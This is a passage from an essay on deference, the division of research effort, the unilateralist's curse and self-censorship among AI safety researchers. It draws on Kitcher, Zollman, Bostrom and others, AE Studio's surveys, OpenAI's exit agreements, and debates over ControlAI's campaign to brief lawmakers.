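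In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's essay, a reader worried that people who only named their sources would stop defending their views, and nobody would find out how good the arguments were. The reader suggested giving both the cause of a belief and the best argument for it, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. For example, someone might say, "I expect this by 2030 mostly because two colleagues do, and the best argument I know is the recent rate of progress on long software tasks." A critic who refutes that argument will understand why the speaker might not change their mind, and will know to talk to the two colleagues next. This seems the most useful habit for everyday conversation, because listeners can use the cause to count independent opinions and can also check the argument.

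### What people bother to post

A newcomer who reads the forums to learn what the community believes may get the opposite impression, that its members hardly agree on anything. Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, observes that people usually take part in LessWrong by offering a unique perspective on AI, while those who agree with existing posts tend to stay quiet. As a result, nearly every view that someone can plausibly argue for gets a post, and the posts are much more varied than the beliefs of the forum's most capable members. Valentine does not count posts or beliefs, but the incentive to offer something different is easy to recognise, and it can hide agreement even where nobody fears disapproval.

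Posts are a biased sample of what a community believes. Suppose 90 of its 100 members accept a claim and 10 reject it. If one in thirty of those who accept the claim writes about it, and three in ten of those who reject it do, a reader will find three posts on each side and may conclude that the community is evenly divided.

Valentine's remedy is to post boring opinions, and the essay lists several that Valentine expects most readers to share. One is that AI able to outperform top experts will probably arrive within three years, with about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. Valentine adds that a higher figure, such as Christiano's 30%, seems reasonable for someone who has read more. If many members posted such lists, readers would understand better what the community believes. They would still need to know where each number came from, or they might count ninety copies of Christiano's estimate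 as ninety independent forecasts.

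## When to act on one's own view and when to hold back

People who have decided whether to agree with a consensus must still decide whether to act on it. A researcher may agree with colleagues that an approach will probably fail and still have good reason to work on it. Someone who is confident that colleagues are wrong to keep a finding secret may still have good reason not to publish it alone.

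### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a ruler who cared only about discovering the truth would assign scientists to rival theories. His example is the eighteenth-century dispute over phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. In his hypothetical case, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowers the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49 at noon on April 23, 1787. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all work on phlogiston that morning and drop it by the afternoon. With the evidence so close, the ruler would prefer to have some chemists working on each theory throughout.

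Suppose ten researchers agree that approach A has a 70% chance of being right and approach B a 30% chance. Nobody can succeed with the wrong approach. n people working on the right one succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, as if each had an independent 20% chance. With all ten on A, the group succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 62%. With seven on A and three on B, the probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁷) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8³), or about 70%.

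| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 66.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 69.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.2% |

Splitting up helps because each extra person on the same approach adds less than the one before. The tenth person on A adds 1.9 percentage points, while the first person on B adds 6. All ten can hold the same credences and still do best by working on different things.

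Kitcher gives a general formula for dividing N workers between two methods. If a method's chance of success with n workers is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited labour and k measures how quickly extra workers help, then the best number to put on the first method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. In the example, k = 0.223, so the best number is 6.9. A group of only four researchers should not split at all, because the fourth would add 7.2 percentage points to the chance of success by working on A and only 6 by working on B. In a group of ten, at least one should work on B only if its chance of being right is above about 12%.

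The calculation assumes that people will recognise a correct answer when they have one. This is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, which was Kitcher's example, but doubtful for AI safety. A team working on B might wrongly conclude that it had made a system safe, and the more approaches a field pursues, the more chances it has to make this mistake. So the case for dividing the work is stronger where good tests exist.

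Nobody assigns scientists to theories as the ruler would, but Kitcher showed that ambition can lead some of them to spread out on their own. Suppose researchers all start on approach A and could switch to B. They care only about winning a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. If there are ten researchers, each has a 6.2% chance of the prize on A and would have a 6% chance by switching to B, so nobody switches. If there are twenty, each has only a 3.5% chance on A, and some switch until sixteen are on A and four on B. Their switching raises the group's chance of success from 69% to 86%, not far below the 90% it could reach with twelve on A and eight on B.

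Some approaches also need several people to make progress, so one person who switches achieves little. Kitcher pointed out that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole team to the new approach. In AI safety, a funder could do the same by paying for a team, although a few funders with similar preferences could just as easily leave an approach with nobody working on it.

### Whether researchers should share less

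Dividing the work won't help for long if everyone returns to A after its first good result. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found in computer simulations that a group can be less likely to settle on the wrong answer when its members know less about one another's results.

In the model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that is very slightly better, at 50.1%. The doctors think the new drug's rate could be either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor makes 1,000 prescriptions of whichever drug seems better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If all the doctors see everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the new drug can lead them all to drop it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only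 two neighbours, the bad luck misleads fewer of them, and somebody usually keeps trying the new drug. The group takes longer to agree but is more often right.

These doctors share honest data and reason correctly from it, so their mistake is different from counting copied opinions as separate evidence. Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. A 1954 study of samples from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria were the main cause.

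*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with many other settings and found that the benefit of sharing less usually disappeared. With ten doctors and a new drug that works 51% of the time, the sparse network's advantage was below two percentage points, and at 52.5% it was gone. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1% success rate, sparse groups always found the better drug and fully connected groups found it 99.12% of the time, but the sparse groups needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected ones. Sharing less helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the rival theories were hard to tell apart.

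Much of AI safety research may meet those conditions, since a given approach often has only a handful of people and few decisive results. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that hiding data is an odd remedy for having too little of it. They suggest encouraging some people to keep testing the less promising theory, or requiring more data before anyone abandons it. They also doubt that anyone knows which model fits a real scientific community. In a related model where researchers often try the option they think is worse, sharing more works better. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that keeping scientists working on different things can also delay agreement on a theory that works. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have particular reason to worry about that delay. The simulations therefore give researchers little reason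 to withhold results, but some reason to be glad when a few colleagues stick with an approach after a disappointing experiment.

### When stubborn people make a reliable group

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved that a method of inquiry can be bad for a person working alone and good for a group, or the other way round. They imagine psychologists testing rival theories of how people form concepts. Each psychologist has a favourite theory, which they test in round n with probability 1/n. Otherwise, they test whichever theory has done best so far. A psychologist who did this alone could get stuck on a poor theory forever, because they might never try the others. But if every theory is at least one psychologist's favourite and they all share their results, they will almost certainly all end up testing the best theory.

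The opposite can happen when people rely on one another to explore. Suppose each psychologist tries a random theory in round n with probability 1/n when working alone, but with probability 1/n² when two colleagues are also supplying data. Over all rounds, the 1/n probabilities add up without limit, so a psychologist working alone never stops exploring. The 1/n² probabilities add up to only about 1.6, so each member of the group soon stops, and all of them may settle on a poor theory.

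These results have limits. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved that a group will succeed if each member's method would succeed whatever the others did, so individual and group standards don't always conflict. The theorems also concern what happens after unlimited time, which AI safety may not have. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of claims that irrational people make up rational groups in real life. They suggest that it is more fruitful to think of information cascades, one prominent example, in terms of cooperation. The same could apply to research. Someone who works on B because seven others are already working on A is rationally cooperating with them.

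### Thinking independently for other people's benefit

People can be useful to a group by working on a different approach or by reaching a separate verdict. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén considers a doctor who is asked for a second opinion. The doctor may well trust the colleague who made the first diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what the symptoms and test results suggest to someone who ignores that diagnosis. Dellsén therefore separates what experts believe from what they accept when speaking as experts. The doctor can let the colleague's view influence what they believe but base the report only on the symptoms and test results, which is much the same as reporting an independent impression.

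If two doctors who are each right 80% of the time agree on a diagnosis, the chance that it is correct can rise from 50% to 94%, but only if they reached it separately. The second doctor is right 80% of the time whether she copies the first or makes her own diagnosis, so the effort of thinking independently helps the patient without making her right more often.

Dellsén offers a general proof that, other things being equal, agreement is better evidence when experts are more independent. *Value of Independence Between Experts* argues that a purely formal proof of this is impossible. Dellsén assumes that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. But if the individual experts in both groups are equally ready to accept the claim, those who influence one another will agree more often overall. The assumption therefore guarantees that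 all of their extra agreement is on false claims. If one assumed instead that the groups were equally likely to agree on a claim when it is false, the less independent group's agreement would be better evidence.

The paper still concludes that independence is valuable, because experts who know different things notice different mistakes. Ten people with identical knowledge only check the same things ten times, even if they work separately. This seems the better explanation, because the 94% in the example depends on the doctors' errors being unrelated, and working in separate rooms doesn't ensure that.

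In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén argues that people can understand a subject without making up their own minds about it. A student can learn from a teacher how to derive the rate at which a disease spreads, and so understand it, without asking whether the teacher is right. This answers one proposed selfish reason for thinking for oneself, that understanding requires it. If Dellsén is right, a newcomer to AI safety can get much of the detail that a copied opinion lacks by asking for explanations, without having to reach a separate verdict.

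Dellsén concludes that the reason to think for oneself is altruistic, and that it applies only to people whom others might consult. An established researcher who is asked for advice by funders has a strong reason to do so, while someone in their first month of a reading group has hardly any. The newcomer may still want the practice, since people may consult them later. Dellsén also allows that other considerations, such as the need to reach agreement quickly, can outweigh the benefit.

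Some effective altruists have suggested that how much people defer should depend on their role. In one version, the same person might play three roles in a week. As a grantmaker, they should defer freely to anyone better informed, because the quality of the grants depends on their being right. As an explorer, looking for ideas that everyone else has missed, they should try not to end up with the same beliefs as other people. As a forecaster, they should aim for accuracy, but also report their opinions in a form that others can safely rely on.

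This advice implies that people should be wary of deferring to grantmakers, who often take their opinions from others. Newcomers may well treat a large grant as a sign that an approach is promising, so a grantmaker who follows the advice should also say whose judgement the grant was based on. Another difficulty is that people choose these roles for themselves, and someone whose idea has failed may prefer the flattering title of "explorer" to admitting the failure.

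### Working on what will probably fail

In the example with ten researchers, the three on B are asked to spend years on an approach that each of them thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong. Kitcher accepts that someone who cared only about their own beliefs would have no reason to do this. He calls people who are willing to do it for the community's sake altruistically rational.

Their work on B still helps, however, because the group's chance of success would fall from 70.0% to 69.1% if one of the three moved to A. So a researcher who wants the problem solved, and doesn't mind who solves it, should stay on B. They can do so without pretending that B is likely to work. Nanda's advice to commit to one agenda out of ten without believing in it applies the same idea to one career.

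The objection is stronger when applied to motivation. People do worse work on things they don't believe in, and Benson-Tilsen lists discouragement among the dangers of deference. Suppose half-heartedness lowers the chance of success that each researcher on B contributes from 20% to 10%. With seven on A and three on B, the group's chance falls to about 63%, which is barely better than putting everyone on A.

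It is therefore much better if the people working on B believe in it more than their colleagues do. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept arguing for continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Du Toit's colleagues could benefit from his work without sharing his confidence, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having a few such people, even if they were unreasonable.

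A field can use this without encouraging overconfidence. Funders can look for people who already give B a 50% chance, and tell them plainly that most others give it 30%. They can also judge the team by how well it tested B, since a team that convincingly shows that B fails has done what the field needed. If funders reward only success, researchers who take their colleagues' credences seriously will have good reason to keep working on A.

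### When one person can act for everyone

Other people can ignore someone's work on an unpopular approach, but they can't ignore the effects of some other acts. Suppose ten teams separately discover a way to remove the safeguards from widely used AI models. Publishing the method would help developers fix the weakness but would help criminals more, so it would do harm on balance. Each team wants to do what is best for the world, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one team publishes.

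*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 10%, this is 41% for five people and 88% for twenty. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or unusually optimistic. The average opinion may be quite accurate, but whether anyone acts depends on the most favourable opinion, which is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

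Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a harder choice in 1939, when he realised that uranium might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on one and told colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but by then he couldn't take the information back.

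### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and describe several ways to follow it. The simplest is for everyone to share their evidence and discuss it, but that may be impossible if they don't know who the others are or if the evidence itself is dangerous.

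Someone who can't consult the others can still take their likely judgements into account. A person's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting, so they should ask how good the act is likely to be if they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one of the paper's calculations, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors are as large as the real differences between acts. A person who alone can act should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. If four can, the threshold rises to one standard deviation.

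People can also keep their own opinion and let the group decide what to do. The paper calls this "comply in action, defy in thought." They can follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If the ten teams voted, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour publishing is about one in 7,000. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975.

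The second half of the slogan matters as much as the first, because a vote, the best remedy for the curse, is useful only if people judge separately. The EA Forum (2022) entry on the curse includes a norm of deferring to other members' "beliefs or actions" among the remedies. If nine of the ten teams deferred in their beliefs by copying the tenth, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall from 65% to 10%, but a vote would also go wrong 10% of the time, so holding one would no longer help.

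### How the principle can silence warnings

The same calculation can support acting alone. Suppose publishing would do a great deal of good, but each team has only a 10% chance of realising this. If the teams decide separately, there is a 65% chance that somebody publishes. If they vote, the chance is one in 7,000. So the principle prevents harm when the lone dissenter is wrong, but it also prevents a benefit when the dissenter is right. Whether it is a good rule for some kind of act depends on how often each case occurs and how much is at stake.

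Bostrom and colleagues consider an objection to deference based on Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember only the mavericks who were right, and that the imagined vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers.

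Including outsiders is reasonable in Ellsberg's case, because officials who want to keep a secret shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether the public may know it. But it makes the principle much less definite, because someone who can choose the voters can often find a group that agrees with them, just as Lewis feared people would choose their experts to suit their opinions. Leaving people out can also bias the vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that those who think an act is harmful may never acquire the ability to do it. For example, a vote among the companies able to build the most advanced AI would leave out anyone who refused to start one because they thought it too dangerous.

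*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. Some people in AI safety have used similar appeals to caution to argue against public advocacy. This use is one-sided, because the original paper applies the idea equally to people who can block an act. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution that all the others support. Likewise, if each of ten committee members can block a good project and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the project has a 65% chance of failing. Requiring everyone to agree before anyone issues a warning therefore gives each person a veto, which produces the same problem in reverse.

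Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the principle of conformity will make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. They think this reluctance was once strong in science and has since weakened, because scientists now win prizes for originality. It may still be strong in a small field whose members depend on the same few employers and funders. It is worth asking whether too many or too few people in the group usually speak out before citing the unilateralist's curse against a colleague.

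### What decides between the two cases

The researcher on approach B should usually go ahead and the team with the dangerous finding should usually hold back, even if both are equally sure that their colleagues are mistaken. The two cases differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake, who bears the consequences, and whether one person acting alone decides the outcome for everyone.

| Act | Can people undo it? | Who bears most of the cost of a mistake? | Does it settle the matter for everyone? |
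|---|---|---|---|
| Working on an unpopular approach | Yes, by changing projects | The researcher and the funder | No |
| Publishing a way to remove safeguards | No | The public | Yes |
| Warning publicly that a system is unsafe | Partly, by answering the warning | The speaker and the developer | Rarely |
| Vetoing a grant | Yes, if another funder exists | The applicant and those the project would have helped | Only if no other funder exists |

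Whether researchers should act on their own view depends on the details of the act as well as its type. A research project based on a minority view can harm people who never agreed to the risk if it involves training a dangerous model, so it then needs the same caution as publishing. A public warning that includes instructions for exploiting a weakness is much harder to undo than one that only says the weakness exists. A researcher who quits a laboratory in protest bears most of the consequences and leaves colleagues free to stay, so the unilateralist's curse gives them little reason to wait for a majority to agree.

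It often helps to take the step that leaves the most choices open. Because publication can't be undone, a team that has found a way around a model's safeguards can first tell the developer privately and ask a few outsiders who don't work together what they would do, then publish later if the developer ignores the problem.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If the developer plans to release the model's weights tomorrow, so that anyone can download and run it, keeping quiet until a committee has met would be as irreversible as publishing the method. The team should tell the developer and the regulator tonight, without waiting for a vote, and it can do so without giving the method to anyone else.

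## How social norms keep questions about strategy from being asked

People hold back questions as well as actions. Suppose a newcomer at an AI safety organisation has spent six months there without hearing anyone discuss whether it should ask the government to restrict AI development. The staff may have considered the idea years ago and rejected it for reasons they still remember. They may never have considered it, because each assumes a policy expert has. Or several of them may think it is a good idea but expect to lose a grant, a friend or a promotion if they bring it up.

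Staff who don't ask about strategy because they assume some expert has it covered are deferring. Others have a view but keep quiet to avoid a penalty, which is self-censorship, though a newcomer may not be able to tell the difference. Telling this second group to trust their own reasoning won't help, because they may already be quite confident of their view.

### How an unpopular norm can last

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately doubt a view but each believes that the others accept it. After a confusing lecture, for example, nobody asks a question, and each student concludes that everyone else understood. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran described a related behaviour, preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. A confused student who praises the lecture's clarity is misrepresenting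 their confusion rather than just hiding it by staying silent, and makes the others feel more alone.

Suppose nine of ten researchers privately think their field should lobby for limits on AI, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of others have. Ana and Ben each need one other person to speak first. The other seven need two, three, and so on up to eight. Nobody will go first, so all ten stay silent, and a visitor would conclude that the field has no interest in lobbying.

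Then Ana takes a job elsewhere and no longer minds going first. She speaks, so Ben does too. The researcher who needed two people to speak first then joins them, followed by the one who needed three, and so on until all nine have spoken. If the researcher who needed two had needed three instead, only Ana and Ben would have spoken. The visitor could thus have counted zero, two or nine supporters, although private support was 90% throughout.

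The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a threshold model of this kind in 1978, and Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Predicting when such a norm will break is very hard because the timing depends on small differences in people's unspoken views.

New evidence can end an information cascade, but the nine researchers already have enough evidence about lobbying. To speak up, they need to learn how many others agree, or to face a smaller penalty for speaking. An anonymous poll might be enough to end the silence if they have only imagined the disapproval, but not if a funder really would drop them.

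### What members think the others believe

One way to look for pluralistic ignorance is to ask people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists this way in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the researchers, and AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers both groups.

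Both groups misjudged their own members' views on several questions. Most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making progress on alignment. About a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that their movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, but the group predicted that more than 40% would. The alignment researchers did accurately guess which lines of research their colleagues found promising.

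More than 60% of the alignment researchers said in an anonymous survey that they supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, at a time when few safety organisations campaigned for a pause. This gap between support and campaigning isn't proof of fear, because someone can consistently support a pause and think it pointless to campaign for one. The published summary doesn't give the researchers' guesses about one another's views on this question, so we can't tell from it whether supporters of a pause thought they were in a minority.

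One critic of the survey quit halfway because it was too long, and suspected that those who finished were mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers in the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so the sample probably over-represents people who read those forums.

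People can also misjudge what their colleagues believe even when no one is afraid to speak, for example by relying on the unrepresentative forum posts that Valentine described. But some people do adjust what they say. One researcher recalled giving lower probabilities of transformative AI than usual in two conversations with people who might find high ones off-putting, and only noticing afterwards. The same researcher had felt uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of AI strategy researchers. If people adjust their answers without noticing, even sincere speakers can give a false picture of what the community believes.

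### What speaking can cost

Employers can punish people directly for speaking out. In 2025, Bagiński and Buteau urged people who had joined AI companies for the sake of safety to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the present race. Several did so in the replies. One, who works on making Anthropic's models more capable, called the world's approach incredibly reckless and said that people could say this inside the company without much penalty, though perhaps not elsewhere.

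Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, declined. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company whom he hoped to influence.

Nate Soares, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, objected that safety researchers who talk cheerfully about technical ideas without ever mentioning that the race seems insane give the false impression that the scientists have things under control. Nanda answered that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause damaging headlines, and that they often insist on editing podcasts. He thought listeners should assume that anyone speaking for a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. He agreed that some listeners would draw the wrong conclusions, but thought this was an acceptable downside. Nanda's silence thus has at least two causes, his considered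 doubt about bans and the repercussions he expects from speaking out, and the doubt would give him reason to decline even if there were no repercussions.

People can also overestimate the consequences of speaking publicly. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being scared to do so even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI. In hindsight, they often couldn't identify anything concrete to fear. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, so working for a leading company doesn't always keep people quiet.

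Contracts can make the penalty for speaking out much more definite. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and had expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released most former employees from the terms.

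Such terms make silence weaker evidence that former employees are satisfied. Suppose satisfied former employees stay silent 95% of the time, and dissatisfied ones would normally stay silent half the time. The satisfied ones are then nearly twice as likely to be silent, so silence is some evidence of satisfaction. If the contract keeps 95% of the dissatisfied ones silent too, silence is no evidence either way. Anyone who took the lack of criticism before May 2024 as a sign that former employees approved of OpenAI was making a mistake they couldn't have detected, because the contract was secret.

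Investments exert a different pressure. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic's stock-market listing made many employees with ties to effective altruism extremely rich. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Someone who owns shares in an AI company, or whose friends do, has a financial reason to hope that nobody slows it down.

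But owning shares adds little to the financial cost of speaking publicly. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares, and a public statement from them has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a law that halves the share price. The expected loss is $250. So shares are more likely to influence what people want to believe and whom they don't want to upset than to make them hide a belief. OpenAI's terms were different because the company could take all the shares of a person who spoke. Wealth can also make people freer to speak, since a rich employee can afford to resign.

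Dependence on a few funders can discourage whole projects. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign strategy of ControlAI, a group that opposes building superintelligence, says that donors repeatedly asked him why he didn't do something less problematic. This is a fundraiser's account of hesitant donors, who may simply have doubted that his plan would work. ControlAI eventually raised the money, but an applicant who hears this question from several of the field's few funders will probably write a less controversial proposal next time.

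Low status may keep people away from political work even when nobody objects to it. In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists thought their community valued high intelligence about 2.5 times as much as it did, and underestimated how much it valued collaboration and skill with people. They also overestimated how useful others thought it was to improve at research and coding, and underestimated how useful others thought it was to get better at communicating ideas. So some people may avoid persuasion and organising because they underestimate how much others respect such work. A less flattering explanation is that many technical people enjoy interpretability research more than meeting politicians, and justify the choice afterwards. Strategic questions would then also go unasked, without anyone suppressing them.

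### Speaking plainly to lawmakers

People who hope to influence officials also choose their words carefully because they want to seem respectable. They try to stay within the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme. Some advocates who mainly fear that superintelligence will kill everyone therefore talk about terrorists or faulty products instead.

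In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that this is usually a mistake. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official, who already shared the view the guests were withholding, replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

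Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the main problem, which a person can do politely and while admitting uncertainty. In his view, people who believe the danger is substantial show a lack of courage when they say that even a tiny chance of disaster deserves attention. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, or when the proposed remedy is far too small for the danger described.

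He also cites the early responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections were also mostly enthusiastic, but famous people who received unsolicited emails seldom replied. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some of them praised the book in private. This is consistent with preference falsification, but politicians have many other reasons not to endorse books.

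These responses are good evidence that some serious people will listen to a blunt warning, but weaker evidence about legislation, because people can praise a book without having to vote against an industry.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As Soares describes it, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought it was slightly too controversial and that a weaker version might have become law. Soares thought it was too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were treating AI regulation as interference with an ordinary new industry. Soares didn't blame them, because he thought nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the evidence fits both views, and that even if courage worked in 2025, that wouldn't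 prove it would have worked in 2023.

A critic in the discussion asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak one. Soares answered that he had advised writing a different bill, openly about extinction. He recalls saying that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate. So the two were partly judging SB 1047 by different goals. An advocate who wants a law this year may reasonably say less than one who wants politicians to understand the problem by the time a much stronger law is possible.

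The critic also thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he started meeting them in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT had come out the previous November, so it's impossible to tell from those meetings how much of the effect came from plain speaking and how much from AI progress. Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but finds it annoying when speakers treat contentious claims as obvious. He recommends stating concerns plainly while making clear which ones may surprise the listener.

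Another participant explained why uncertainty, rather than fear, can make someone speak cautiously. Many Iranians who opposed the Shah were right that his rule was bad, but what replaced it mattered enormously. This participant similarly thought that a coalition to stop AI could make things worse, and didn't want to call for a stop without saying what kind. Someone else pointed out that people who wish the race would stop, but doubt that anyone can stop it well, often end up telling outsiders only that stopping is naive. The first participant admitted having sometimes done this. Experts who do this aren't lying, but outsiders never learn that they think the situation is crazy.

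### ControlAI and its critics

In February 2026, Alfour made the stronger accusation that for ten years the AI safety community had kept finding alternatives to telling the public and politicians about extinction and how to prevent it. Technical people could join a company's safety team or test its models, policy experts could work at think tanks that hardly mentioned extinction, and donors could fund any of these. Each choice was defensible, but he saw a pattern in them, which he called the Spectre and attributed to fear, self-interest, a taste for overly clever plans and a reluctance to upset friends at AI companies.

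His evidence was ControlAI's own campaign in Britain. Experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation, but ControlAI raised all three anyway. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. Alfour concluded that politicians are easy to persuade, since they don't want to die either, but that it is hard to get their attention and to find something they can do.

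A reader of the list counted only about 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The statement called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised, and did not ask for a ban. The reader noted that 33 members had recently signed a motion about the harms of AI chatbots, so it may not be hard to find 35 who will sign something critical of AI. He looked up five of the 35 and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. He was also unimpressed by the debates in the Lords, which has limited power and discusses several subjects every working day.

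Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would tolerate. The campaign supports this narrower claim fairly well, since 112 lawmakers signed a statement that mentions extinction. The figures are weaker evidence of how easily lawmakers in general would agree, because those who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. They provide almost no evidence about whether ControlAI's work reduces the danger more than other people's, which the reader thought Alfour needed to show before accusing others of avoidance.

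Other replies gave ordinary reasons for choosing different work. A good physicist may be more useful in interpretability than in Parliament. Campaigners also need evidence, and Lake's speech had relied heavily on Apollo Research's experiments with AI models, the sort of work Alfour had called a distraction. Calling people afraid also doesn't answer policy objections like that of one reader, who found the case for danger convincing but disliked the idea of giving governments the control over computers and privacy that a ban might require.

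Alfour's theory is also hard to test, because almost any choice except his own counts as a sign of the Spectre. If a reader's first instinct was to object, he even asked them to consider why. Yudkowsky advised showing that an idea is wrong before explaining why people believe it.

But part of Alfour's case doesn't depend on ControlAI's results. He thinks people who believe in extinction risk and advise on AI policy have a duty to make that belief clear, whether or not it helps them win. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, held ControlAI to a similar standard. He called its earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading, and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour rejected the charge and pointed to the harms the campaign had described, such as fraud and sexual abuse.

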